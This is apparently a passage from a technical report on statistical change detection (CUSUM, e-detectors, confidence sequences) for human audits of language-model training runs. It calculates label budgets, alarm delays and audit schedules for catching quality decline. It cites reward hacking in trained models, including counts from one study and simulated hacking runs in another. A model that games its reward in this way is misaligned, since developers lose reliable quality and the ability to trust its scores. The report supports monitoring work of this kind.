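These guarantees limit false alarms but do not ensure fast detection. A test that starts at the first checkpoint has the same weakness as the pooled tests described earlier, because good results from early audits offset later evidence of a decline.

With λ = 0.2, a healthy audit with 60 wins multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.63. After 20 such audits, the gambler has 0.00008 left and must multiply it by about 240,000 to reach the alarm threshold of 20. If every audit matched its true win rate, the alarm would come at checkpoint 34, a delay of 13 checkpoints. After 200 healthy audits, the delay would be 33 checkpoints. Larger bets delay the alarm further. With λ = 0.5, the gambler would still have less than the initial wealth at checkpoint 40.

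A single confidence sequence has a similar problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses a detector that raises an alarm when a later interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. The probability that this detector ever gives a false alarm is at most α. But when drift begins after a long healthy period, the delay in detecting it grows roughly with the square root of the number of healthy observations.

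### Restarting the bet

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues solve this by adding a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at regular intervals, for example at the start of every audit. Each gambler bets only on labels collected after joining, so the latest gamblers have lost nothing on the earlier healthy audits. If Lₜ is the factor by which audit t multiplies the wealth of everyone in the game, two simple e-detectors are

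total wealth: Mₜ = Lₜ · (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

wealth of the richest gambler: Mₜ = Lₜ · max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Both start from M₀ = 0. They generalise the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and CUSUM by replacing the likelihood ratio with any fair or unfavourable bet.

As with Shiryaev–Roberts, the total in a healthy run grows by at most one per audit on average, so an alarm limit of 800 guarantees an average run length of at least 800 audits. Here the guarantee holds for any distribution of labels between 0 and 1 with a healthy mean. The auditor can check after every label and stop grading partway through an audit, because each audit still adds only one gambler.

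The total reaches 214 at checkpoint 28 and 961 at checkpoint 29 on the nine invented audits from the previous section, with λ = 0.2 and a fresh start at checkpoint 21. A limit of 800 gives an alarm at checkpoint 29, the same checkpoint at which the CUSUM and EWMA charts alarm.

The richest gambler has only 294 by then, too little to trigger an alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend the total because, at the same limit, it is never slower than the richest gambler's wealth and has the same guarantee. The standard CUSUM uses a much lower limit to make up for this. Its threshold of h = 5s corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or about 148, but this gives a run length of 930 only if the audit results have the assumed normal distribution.

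### Two kinds of guarantee

If nothing changes, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a test at α = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of never giving a false alarm. For the e-detectors above, α guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/α and does not limit the probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed average is 20 audits, no better than testing each audit separately at the 5% level.

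The auditor can limit the chance of any false alarm by dividing one unit of wealth equally among all the gamblers instead of giving each a full unit. With 40 planned audits, each gambler gets 1/40, and the alarm comes when their combined wealth reaches 20. This is equivalent to giving each gambler a full unit and setting the limit at 800. For a run of planned length, one rule therefore gives both guarantees, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over 40 audits and an average run length of at least 800 if monitoring continued.

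If the run has no planned end, the shares must shrink so that they never add up to more than 1. A common choice gives 6/(π²j²) to the gambler who starts at audit j. The gambler who starts at audit 21 gets about 0.0014 and must multiply it by about 14,500 to reach 20, compared with 800 under equal shares. At audit 201, the required factor is about 1.3 million. Because wealth grows exponentially during a sustained decline, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the onset time, but no finite limit on the delay covers every possible onset.

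The auditor can also divide wealth among prompt categories. Suppose each of 20 categories gets a new gambler at each of 40 audits, so every gambler starts with 1/800 of the wealth. If one category fails completely, one gambler's wealth must grow by a factor of 16,000 to trigger an alarm. With λ = 2, each loss multiplies wealth by 2.2, so 13 straight losses are enough. At five labels per category, the alarm would come during the third audit after the failure began, although the overall win rate would have fallen by only 0.03. The risk of any false alarm across all categories and checkpoints stays below 5%.

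### Detecting a change without a known baseline

So far, the gambler has needed to know what counts as healthy. Two methods by Shekhar and Ramdas, which convert any confidence sequence into a change detector, don't need this information.

The first method uses backward confidence sequences. After each new observation, the auditor calculates two confidence sequences, a forward one from the oldest observation to the newest and a backward one from the newest to the oldest. If quality has changed, the forward sequence will settle near the old mean and the backward sequence near the new one. The auditor raises an alarm when their intervals don't overlap. The average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm, is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

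For the delay, let w(n) be the width of the confidence interval after n observations. Suppose h observations precede a change of size Δ, and let u be the smallest number of later observations for which

w(h) + w(u) < Δ.

The expected delay is at most 3u/(1 − α) if the forward sequence contained the old mean until the change and there is enough healthy data to make w(h) smaller than Δ. If quality changes almost immediately, no method without a baseline can detect that an earlier, better state existed.

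The second method, from *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, also by Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), starts a new forward sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. Backward sequences usually require independent observations, because the mathematics must also work with time reversed, but forward sequences do not. The new method also guarantees an average run length of 1/α, about twice that of the backward method, with the same bound on the delay. If the auditor knows the healthy range, the method can raise an alarm when the sequences together rule out every value in that range.

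This approach extends Lorden's 1971 method, which starts a new sequential test at every observation and stops when any test rejects the hypothesis of no change. If each test has at most probability α of ever giving a false alarm, the average run length is again at least 1/α.

Detection can take much longer when the means before and after the change are unknown. Shekhar and Ramdas simulated normal data with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations. In the one trial they show in detail, the backward method gave an alarm 464 observations after the change. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM designed with both means known would take about 144 observations, even with an average run length of 100,000. The gap is large, though one trial cannot establish the average delay. Across many trials, the delay was roughly proportional to 1/Δ², as it is for CUSUM, where Δ is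 the size of the change in mean.

### Monitoring deployed models

Most work applying these methods to machine learning concerns models already in use, which stay fixed while their inputs change. In a training run, the model changes while the prompts come from a stable source. The same mathematics applies because the methods only require a series of bounded scores.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to ignore harmless changes. They first measure the model's average error on a labelled sample from before deployment and calculate an upper confidence bound, U. After deployment, they calculate a lower confidence bound Lₙ that remains valid however often they update it. They raise an alarm when

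Lₙ > U + ε,

where ε is the largest increase in error that they are willing to tolerate. Splitting the permitted risk between the two bounds keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below the chosen level, including the risk from estimating the baseline. Labels can arrive late or in batches.

In their simulations, they set ε to 0.05 and used 1,000 baseline labels, which put U about 0.025 above the measured error. They then drew 40 batches of 50 labels from a population with a different mix of classes, repeating this 250 times for each of 20 mixes. The betting bounds detected harmful changes most often and with the fewest labels.

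The same settings would make the test slow in the running example. Even with perfect knowledge of current quality, the test could not raise an alarm until the win rate had fallen by about 7.5 points, which happens between checkpoints 27 and 28. Uncertainty in Lₙ adds further delay.

In another simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the class mix gradually, in steps of 0.1 every 200 observations. The betting bounds they used assume a constant mean, so they switched to an empirical Bernstein bound from Howard and colleagues, which estimates the variance from the data and remains valid for the average of a changing mean. With this bound, they consistently detected the increase in error.

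They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. For handwritten digits, they checked for a ten-point increase in error using batches of 50 images and ran each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although people might consider it the mildest corruption. The test raised no alarm on clean images.

The model gave each colour photograph a set of candidate labels meant to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog at three levels of severity and allowed that rate to fall by five points. Only the heaviest fog consistently lowered it by more than that. A test that tolerates visible but harmless changes would also be useful during training, when a model's style may change without any loss of quality.

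However, these experiments mostly test a shift that is present when monitoring begins. The bound for a changing mean covers the average error since the start, so a long healthy period would dilute a later decline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all time steps so far, with the same effect. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Lorden's restarts as a way to turn their test into a change detector.

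Shekhar and Ramdas applied their backward method to the same problem by comparing an upper bound on the model's earlier error with a lower bound on its recent error. They tested it on a simple two-class problem in which the average loss rose by about 0.16. None of these studies involved human grading of a language model during training, so their results support the false-alarm guarantees but are little evidence of how fast an actual audit would detect a decline.

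### How much speed do the weaker assumptions cost?

The next table shows when several methods would raise an alarm in the running example, using the same limits as before, if every audit's observed win rate exactly matched the true one. Real alarms would vary around these dates.

| Method | Guarantee against false alarms | Alarm at checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CUSUM | Average run length about 930, if audit results are normal | 29 |
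| E-detector, 40 planned audits | At most 5% over the run | 29 |
| E-detector, no planned end | At most 5% ever | 31 |
| Repeated confidence sequences, healthy range known | Average run length at least 800 | 31 |
| Single bet from the first checkpoint | At most 5% ever | 34 |
| Repeated confidence sequences, baseline unknown | Average run length at least 800 | 36 |

The e-detectors use λ = 0.2. The repeated confidence sequences start a new sequence at each audit and use normal mixture boundaries tuned to 1,000 labels. A better-tuned or variance-adaptive boundary could detect drift somewhat faster.

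For win/loss labels with a known baseline and a planned end, the e-detector detects drift as fast as CUSUM, because the mean completely determines the distribution of a win/loss label and the betting method doesn't have to allow for other distributions. The e-detector in the second row is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for win/loss data. Most of the extra delay in the other rows comes from additional requirements, such as protection over an unlimited run or detection without a baseline.

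The delay added by weaker assumptions is clearer for graded scores, such as ratings from 0 to 1. Moustakides proved that a CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when it uses the correct distributions before and after the change. Shekhar and Ramdas show that repeated betting confidence sequences come within a constant factor of the best possible delay for independent bounded scores when the distribution before the change is known, even if the one after it is not. That factor can still add several checkpoints of delay in a run of 40.

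The betting approach has an advantage when the noise is hard to estimate. If graders label several outputs for each prompt, the labels for the same prompt are correlated, and a CUSUM that assumes independence will give too many false alarms. Betting on each label separately would also be unfair, because the first few labels for a prompt help predict the rest. The auditor can instead average each prompt's labels into a single score between 0 and 1 and bet on that, without estimating how strongly the labels are correlated.

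With anytime-valid tests, the auditor can also order more labels because of a disappointing result, which alpha spending does not strictly permit. The extra labels must come from new, randomly sampled outputs, and the auditor must count all of them.

None of this protects against a wrong baseline. If the auditor sets m at 0.622 when the healthy win rate is 0.60, expected wealth grows by about 55% per audit even though quality hasn't changed, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. As with CUSUM, the auditor can use a cautious baseline or, when quality should improve, an expected curve from earlier healthy runs. With a curve, m differs from audit to audit, and the auditor must fix each value before grading begins.

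An e-detector with a planned end is therefore a good choice for a run of win/loss audits, since it detects drift as quickly as a CUSUM here and its false-alarm limit doesn't depend on a normal approximation. A CUSUM is still a good option for graded scores when earlier runs give a reliable estimate of the scores' distribution. Repeated confidence sequences suit an auditor who has no trustworthy baseline but has collected many healthy labels and can accept a later alarm.

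## How many labels per checkpoint does a given drift rate require?

The label budget is the amount of evidence a detector needs before it raises an alarm, divided by the amount each label supplies. If the win rate falls by one percentage point per checkpoint, an alarm at the tenth audit of the decline takes about 87 labels per checkpoint, and an alarm at the fifth takes about 608.

### Adding up the evidence

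Let m be the number of audits from the onset to the alarm, counting both, so that the delay T is m − 1. Let Fⱼ be the fall in the true mean by the j-th of these audits. If the labels are independent and the auditor knows the shape of the decline, audit j raises the log-likelihood ratio by nFⱼ²/(2σ²) on average. The total has to reach about log γ, so

n(F₁² + F₂² + … + Fₘ²) / (2σ²) ≈ log γ.

This equation follows from Lorden's bound for a sudden, constant change. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the bound to changes that grow or fade. The paper proves that, as γ becomes very large, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than the equation implies, and that a CUSUM designed for the actual shape of the change achieves that delay. Setting the alarm threshold at log γ guarantees an average run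 length of at least γ.

For the three main shapes, the equation gives

step of size Δ: m ≈ 2σ² log γ / (nΔ²)

ramp of δ per checkpoint: n ≈ 2σ² log γ / (δ²(1² + 2² + … + m²)) ≈ 6σ² log γ / (δ²m³)

slow curve, falling by c·j² after the peak: m ≈ (10σ² log γ / (nc²))^(1/5)

In the running example, take σ = 0.5 and γ = 800, which limits the risk of a false alarm to about 5% over 40 audits. Then 2σ² log γ = 0.5 × 6.68 = 3.34. The squares from 1 to 10 add up to 385, so an alarm at the tenth audit takes 3.34/(0.0001 × 385) ≈ 87 labels per checkpoint. The table gives the results for other delays:

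| Audits from onset to alarm (m) | Delay (T) | Labels per checkpoint | Labels from onset to alarm | Labels over 40 checkpoints | Fall in win rate at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2,388 | 7,164 | 95,520 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4 | 608 | 3,040 | 24,320 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9 | 87 | 870 | 3,480 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 14 | 27 | 405 | 1,080 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 19 | 12 | 240 | 480 | 0.20 |

At $16 per judgment, the lawyers' rate from earlier, the labels needed for an alarm at the fifth audit would cost about $390,000 over the whole run, and those for an alarm at the tenth about $56,000. At the crowd workers' rate of 8.3 cents, they would cost about $2,000 and $290.

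*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) derives the ramp formula for normally distributed data. The formula implies that the detection delay is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the slope, so a slope nine times as steep should shorten the delay by a factor of 4.3. In the paper's simulations, where 10 of 100 data streams began to drift, that increase in slope shortened the average delay from 54.2 observations to 12.7, also a factor of 4.3.

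The equation is a first-order approximation. With 100 labels per audit, it predicts an alarm between the ninth and tenth audits, while the standard CUSUM described earlier raises its alarm after 8.5 audits on average. The equation slightly overestimates the delay here because its threshold of log γ is higher than necessary. The overestimate is larger for small, sudden falls. For a fall of 0.03, the equation gives 37 audits, while Siegmund's approximation gives 22 for a well-tuned CUSUM.

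These delays are also typical values, and many runs will exceed them. After the onset, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance equal to twice its mean. For a 90% chance that it has passed log 800 by a given audit, its mean must be about 13.3 instead of 6.7, which takes twice as many labels.

### What extra labels buy

In the table, catching the ramp in half the time takes seven to eight times as many labels. The exponent in each formula determines this trade-off. Cao and colleagues give the general rule that if the evidence grows as mʳ, the delay grows as the r-th root of log γ, where r is 1 for a step, 3 for a ramp and 5 for the slow curve.

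| Shape of decline | Labels needed to halve the delay | Effect on delay of making false alarms ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 times as many | 34% longer |
| Ramp | about 8 times | 10% longer |
| Slow curve | about 32 times | 6% longer |

A stricter limit on false alarms therefore requires relatively few extra labels. Raising γ from 800 to 8,000 increases the requirement for an alarm at the tenth audit from 87 labels to 117.

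Extra labels shorten the detection delay least when a decline accelerates exponentially, as when a shortcut spreads by a constant factor per checkpoint. Liang and colleagues show that the delay then grows with the logarithm of log γ, and it falls with the logarithm of the number of labels. If the damage doubles at every checkpoint, four times as many labels bring the alarm forward by just one checkpoint. The earlier alarm is still valuable because it halves the loss. In the running example, the win rate would have fallen by about 16 points at the alarm with 100 labels per audit, and by 8 points with 400.

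A developer may care more about the loss of quality at the alarm than about the delay. Let F be that loss. For a ramp, F = δm, and the number of labels between onset and alarm is

n·m ≈ 6σ² log γ / F².

The drift rate no longer appears in the formula. If the win rate fell by 0.005 per checkpoint instead of 0.01, an alarm at a loss of 0.10 would take 47 labels at each of 20 audits, or 940 in total, compared with 870 for the faster decline. The same calculation gives 2σ² log γ/F² for a step and 10σ² log γ/F² for the slow curve. A planner who doesn't know the drift rate can therefore start from the largest acceptable loss. Halving that loss roughly quadruples the labels needed after the onset, and the audits before the onset also cost money.

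### Converting delay into further optimization

A delay of nine checkpoints may be a small part of one run but longer than another entire run. Abahana saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in runs of 1,200 steps, so nine checkpoints would be 1,800 steps. Training steps are a convenient unit within one training recipe, but they don't measure how far the model has moved.

The KL divergence does measure this. Gao and colleagues found that √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps when there is no KL penalty. If that holds and quality peaks at checkpoint 20, √KL at checkpoint 30 is about 1.5 times its value at the peak, and KL is about 2.25 times. With a penalty, the same ten-checkpoint delay may add little optimization, so the auditor should use the measured divergence.

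The slow curve from earlier, which rises from a win rate of 0.50 to 0.60 at checkpoint 20 and then declines, gives the following requirements for an auditor who knows the peak level and charts the gold mean:

| Audits after the peak | Labels per checkpoint | √KL relative to the peak | Share of the gain lost | Fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251,000 | 1.25 | 3% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 10,900 | 1.5 | 11% | 0.011 |
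| 20 | 464 | 2 | 39% | 0.039 |
| 29 | 87 | 2.45 | 75% | 0.075 |

The figures come from the full curve. Near the peak, the fall is close to c·j², with c = 0.10/(2 × 20²) = 0.000125, but farther out this approximation overstates the fall. With 100 labels, the fifth-root formula gives an alarm after about 25 audits, while the full curve gives one after 29, at checkpoint 49.

With the 87 labels that are enough to detect the ramp after ten audits, detection on the slow curve thus takes 29 audits. Even so, quality has fallen less by the time of the alarm, by 0.075 instead of 0.10. Wasted training may be the larger problem, because √KL has more than doubled since the peak without any benefit.

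### When charting the gap needs fewer labels

The gold curve is flat at its peak, so the gold mean provides almost no evidence of a decline in the first few audits after the peak. The gap between the proxy score and the gold mean can reveal the problem sooner, because the proxy score keeps rising and the gap is hardly any noisier than the gold mean alone.

The advantage is clearest when quality stalls. Suppose the win rate has been rising by 0.005 per checkpoint and then stays at 0.60 while the proxy keeps rising at its old rate. A chart designed to detect falls in the gold mean has nothing to detect. But the gold score falls a further 0.005 below the level predicted from the proxy at each checkpoint. With 100 labels per audit, a detector would need about 16 audits to catch this ramp.

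Charting the gap also detects drift sooner on the slow curve. Suppose the proxy rises steadily, and the auditor knows exactly how fast the gold score was rising with it at checkpoint 10 and extends that rate as a straight line. By checkpoint 30, the win rate has fallen only 0.011 from its peak but is 0.065 below the line. With 100 labels, the gap chart would raise an alarm at about checkpoint 33, when the win rate is 0.018 below its peak. A chart of the gold mean would not raise one until checkpoint 49.

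This advantage depends on an accurate line. As calculated earlier, a line fitted to ten audits of 100 labels is uncertain by about 13 percentage points by checkpoint 30, twice the shortfall it is meant to detect. The auditor therefore needs to estimate the slope from earlier runs or from much larger early audits. With about 3,300 labels per checkpoint, the gap chart would raise its alarm at the peak, and with more labels it would raise it while the model was still improving.

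If quality is flat during healthy training and then falls, as in the running example, the decline is the same size on both charts. The gold mean is then the better choice because it doesn't require fitting a relationship to the proxy.

### Rare failures

If a failure affects a proportion p of outputs, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An audit of 100 outputs has a 0.6% chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of outputs and a 37% chance of missing one that affects 1%. For a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects a fraction p of outputs, the auditor needs about 3/p outputs. The exact numbers are 59 at a rate of 5%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

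One example is enough only if graders can recognise the failure and healthy models almost never produce it. In Abahana's data, 37 of 256 comparisons counted as reward hacking under the most aggressive training, so a random sample of 20 would probably include one. But by the coin-flip comparison used earlier, chance alone would produce about 30 of the 256.

A failure with a low healthy rate is much easier to detect if graders mark it separately. Suppose a severe error occurs in 0.5% of healthy outputs and later in 5%. Each label then adds an average of

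0.05 log(0.05/0.005) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.995) ≈ 0.071

to the log-likelihood ratio, so about 94 labels supply the 6.68 that an alarm requires. If the error turns a win rate of 0.60 into zero on the affected outputs, the overall win rate falls by about 0.03, and detecting that from wins and losses takes about 3,700 labels. Asking graders one extra question about severe errors could thus save many labels, provided the auditor has anticipated the type of error.

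### When to chart prompt categories separately

When the win rate falls by D on only a fraction q of prompts, the pooled mean falls by qD, so detecting the change in the pooled mean takes 1/q² times as many labels as detecting a fall of D on every prompt. A separate chart for the affected category shows the full fall of D, but only a fraction q of the labels belong to that category. Separate charts therefore reduce the total number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/q, not counting the extra labels needed to control false alarms across several charts.

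With K categories, each chart needs a threshold of log(Kγ) to keep the overall average run length at γ or more. For 20 categories and γ = 800, the threshold rises from 6.68 to 9.68. The table gives the total number of labels after a sudden fall, when the 20 categories are equally common:

| Change in win rate | Pooled chart | Separate chart for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.60 in one category | 3,700 | 270 |
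| Falls by 0.20 in one category | 33,400 | 2,400 |
| Falls by 0.03 in every category | 3,700 | 108,000 |

The last figure is what any one category's chart would need to detect the fall on its own. With 20 charts running, the first alarm would come sooner, but pooling is still better for a decline that affects all prompts.

An auditor who doesn't know which kind of decline to expect can run both the pooled chart and the separate charts, giving each half of the allowed false alarms. This adds log 2, or 0.69, to every threshold, which requires about 10% more labels for the pooled chart and 7% more for the separate ones.

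If a decline affects several categories, the auditor can also combine their evidence. Cao and colleagues' method assigns each stream a probability of being affected, which gives more weight to streams with stronger signs of change. It worked nearly as well when this probability differed from the true share of affected streams. When 10 of 100 streams were drifting slowly, adjusting the probabilities to the data reduced the average delay from 54 observations to 39.

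Separate charts help only if the categories match the failure. Past failures could guide the choice of categories if some prompts were more prone to fail than others, but the number of repeat failures in Abahana is no evidence of this. Abahana reports 127 cases of reward hacking across 64 prompts, each of which appeared in 30 comparisons, and 38 prompts had more than one case. If the cases had fallen on prompts at random, about 38 prompts would have had more than one.

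Keeping the mix of categories fixed in each audit also makes the pooled mean slightly less noisy. If the categories' win rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, this lowers the variance from 0.24 to 0.23, or by about 4%. Being able to find a local failure is a much stronger reason to divide the prompts.

### Allowances for real audits

The basic formula assumes a known drift rate, a known baseline and independent labels. Real audits rarely meet all three conditions.

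The detector usually needs only a rough guess of the slope, because it also searches over possible onsets. If the assumed slope is too steep, a later onset fits the recent audits almost as well, and if it is too shallow, an earlier one does. For a long ramp, guessing twice or half the true slope keeps about 90% of the evidence, and guessing four times the true slope keeps 64%. Three charts tuned to slopes of δ/4, δ and 4δ would cover a wide range. Sharing the false-alarm allowance among them adds log 3 to the threshold, so the total increase in labels is up to about 30%.

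A chart designed for a sudden step also keeps about 89% of the evidence from a ramp if it is tuned to a step two-thirds the size of the fall expected by the time of the alarm. This agrees with simulations by Cao and colleagues, in which charts for sudden shifts were almost as fast as their slope detector but much worse at estimating when the change began.

The auditor can instead estimate the slope from the data at every audit. The thresholds proven safe for this approach can be very conservative. For a single series with γ = 800 and a search over the last 20 audits, Cao and colleagues prove that a threshold of about 39 is safe, which is nearly six times log γ. The auditor should therefore set the threshold by simulation.

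If the detector searches only a limited window of past data, that window must also be long enough to cover the expected detection delay. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, short windows considerably slowed detection of a fading change but made little difference when the change grew exponentially.

**Estimated baseline.** If the healthy mean comes from h earlier audits of the same size, the sum of squares in the ramp formula becomes

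(1² + … + m²) − (1 + … + m)² / (h + m).

For an alarm at the tenth audit, estimating the baseline from 20 audits reduces this sum from 385 to 284 and raises the requirement from 87 labels to 118. With only five baseline audits, the requirement is 182 labels. If the auditor must also estimate a healthy upward trend from the 20 baseline audits, the requirement rises to 315 labels.

An unknown baseline can delay detection more when the change is small. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, simulated a chart that estimates both the mean and the standard deviation, with an average run length of 500. The chart took 335 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation that came after 25 healthy observations, and 107 to detect the same shift after 100 healthy observations. The CUSUM with a known baseline, described earlier, takes about 38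 at a similar average run length. Ross's chart also tests for changes in variance, so the unknown baseline doesn't explain the whole difference.

**Correlated labels.** If graders label k outputs per prompt and any two labels for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the required number of labels grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, ρ is one third, so sampling five outputs per prompt requires 2.3 times as many labels as sampling one. The same formula applies to grader effects. If each grader labels 20 outputs and labels from the same grader have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement nearly doubles.

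Correlation between audits also makes the average run length less informative. Liang and colleagues warn that with dependent data, a long average run length doesn't guarantee a small probability of a false alarm in any given period. The auditor should therefore use simulation to estimate that probability for the planned run.

Anytime-valid methods may need no more labels than the basic formula gives, because the e-detectors of Shin and colleagues also use a threshold of log γ. Protection over a run with no planned end takes about 43% more labels, because the bet that starts at audit 21 must then grow by a factor of 14,500 instead of 800, as calculated earlier. Detection with no known baseline requires far more. In the earlier comparison, repeated confidence sequences raised their alarm at the 16th audit after onset, while an e-detector did so at the ninth. By the ramp formula, they would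 need about five times as many labels to match the e-detector's delay.

The table applies each allowance separately to the alarm at the tenth audit:

| Condition | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Basic formula | 87 |
| Slope known only to within a factor of two | 98 |
| Baseline estimated from 20 audits | 118 |
| No planned end | 124 |
| 90% chance of an alarm by the tenth audit | 173 |
| Baseline estimated from five audits | 182 |
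| Five outputs per prompt | 203 |
| Healthy level and trend both estimated from 20 audits | 315 |

The factors roughly multiply. An auditor should plan for about 260 independent labels per checkpoint, three times the basic figure, to have a 90% chance of an alarm by the tenth audit when the slope is known to within a factor of two and a flat baseline is estimated from 20 audits. Over 40 checkpoints that is roughly 10,500 labels, which would cost about $168,000 at the lawyers' rate or $870 at the crowd workers' rate.

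## When should audits happen, and which outputs should be labelled?

An auditor with a fixed label budget has to decide when to audit and which outputs to label. The 4,000 labels in the running example could cover 40 audits of 100 outputs or four audits of 1,000. For a slow decline, this choice has little effect on the average detection delay unless the audits are very far apart. An auditor can save more labels by auditing less often while a run looks healthy, and by using an automatic judge to choose which outputs people grade.

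### Many small audits or a few large ones

In the label-budget formula, the evidence from one audit is proportional to the number of labels times the square of the fall in the mean. When the mean falls slowly, the total fall so far is nearly the same at neighbouring checkpoints, so 500 labels at one checkpoint give about as much evidence as 100 labels at each of five neighbouring ones.

To compare schedules fairly, the auditor has to hold the false-alarm rate constant per checkpoint, not per audit. If a chart's average run length is 160 audits, a false alarm comes after an average of 160 checkpoints when every checkpoint is audited, but after 800 when every fifth one is. Quality-control researchers therefore measure the average time to signal. *Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022) sets charts to the same average time to a false alarm, then compares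 how soon they detect a real change.

The next table does the same for the running example. Each schedule uses an average of 100 labels per checkpoint and has about a 5% risk of a false alarm over 40 checkpoints. Each entry is the number of checkpoints from the onset of drift to the alarm, counting both, averaged over every possible onset position between two audits. The entries assume that each audit supplies exactly its expected evidence.

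| Audit every | Labels per audit | Ramp of 0.01 per checkpoint (range) | Sudden fall of 0.10 | Sudden fall of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint | 100 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 checkpoints | 200 | 9.5 (9–10) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 checkpoints | 500 | 9 (7–11) | 3 | 3 |
| 10 checkpoints | 1,000 | 9.5 (5–14) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 checkpoints | 2,000 | 13.5 (4–23) | 10.5 | 10.5 |

For the ramp, the average barely changes until the audits are 20 checkpoints apart. The differences between the first four rows come mostly from rounding up to a whole audit and from the slightly lower threshold that fewer audits require. But wide spacing makes the delay less predictable. With an audit every ten checkpoints, the win rate could have fallen by 0.05 to 0.14 at the alarm, depending on when the onset came.

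When a fall is large and sudden, nearly all the delay in detecting it comes from waiting for the next audit. One hundred labels are enough to detect a fall of 0.30, so bigger audits would not shorten the delay. When a change can begin partway through a group of observations, *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) accounts for this wait by adding half the group's length to the average time to signal.

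Fixed costs favour fewer audits. Suppose that preparing the outputs and briefing the graders costs as much as 50 labels per audit. With a budget worth 4,000 labels, forty audits would use up half of it this way, and eight would use up a tenth. The delay in detecting a ramp varies inversely with the cube root of the number of labels, so losing half the labels lengthens it by 26%, while losing a tenth lengthens it by about 4%. At that cost, auditing every five checkpoints works well for the ramp, but it adds about two checkpoints to the average delay for a shortcut that spreads almost at once.

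If a KL penalty keeps the model from changing much late in training, audits at regular step intervals will repeatedly grade nearly the same model. Spacing the audits evenly in √KL avoids this.

### Stopping after two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied audit spacing in a simulated computing platform shared by many customers. The method adds to the scheduler, the program that assigns GPUs to training jobs. EvalStop stops a job after its evaluation score falls k times in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and releases the GPUs; k is 2 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores represent results on a benchmark or similar test, so the simulator counts GPU time for each evaluation but no human labour.

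Each simulation had 200 jobs, and 80% of them were RLHF runs. Of the RLHF runs, 60% were reward-hacking runs, in which the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the others, the score rose throughout, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues hid these labels from the scheduler and repeated the simulation with five random seeds.

With an evaluation every 15% of training, EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. The reported false-positive rate was 1.5%. Of two simpler rules, stopping every RLHF run at 65% of training caught all the hacking runs, but only 57% of the runs it stopped were hacking. The other, based on a plateau in the training loss, caught only 38% of the hacking runs. EvalStop also shortened the average time to complete a job by 9%.

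More frequent evaluation saved more computation:

| Evaluation every | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|
| 5% of training | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

These savings are weaker evidence for frequent audits than they appear, because the last row mostly reflects a stopping rule that requires two falls. With evaluations at 30%, 60% and 90% of training, a run that peaks between 55% and 75% will normally show its first fall at 90%. The second can then come only at the end of training, when stopping saves nothing. A detector that could act on one large fall would avoid this problem.

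The 24.1% compute saving in the first row is higher than correct stops alone could produce. Hacking runs made up 60% of RLHF runs, and on average 35% of training remained after the peak. Stopping every hacking run at its peak would therefore save about 21% of planned compute, and waiting for two falls would save less. EvalStop must also have stopped some healthy runs, or stopped some hacking runs before their peak. Zhang and colleagues give no precision or false-positive rate for this spacing.

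Frequent evaluation makes false stops more likely because a healthy score rises less between evaluations, while the noise in each stays the same. The comparison also doesn't hold evaluation effort fixed, since evaluating every 5% of training takes three times as many evaluations as every 15%. With a fixed number of human labels, each of the more frequent audits would have a third as many labels and be 1.7 times as noisy.

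EvalStop's 1.5% false-positive rate also needs correcting. The rule that stops every RLHF run, including all the healthy ones, has a reported false-positive rate of only 64.5%. This makes sense only if the denominator includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which are easier to classify. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate is about 1.5/64.5, or 2.3%.

That is still low, but it depends on healthy scores that keep rising. On a flat run with independent noise, any three consecutive audits are equally likely to come in each of six orders, and one of those orders is two falls in a row. The rule can therefore stop the run at the third audit with probability 1/6. The mean number of audits until the first double fall is

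(√3/2) · e^(1/2) / cos(√3/2 + π/6) ≈ 7.9.

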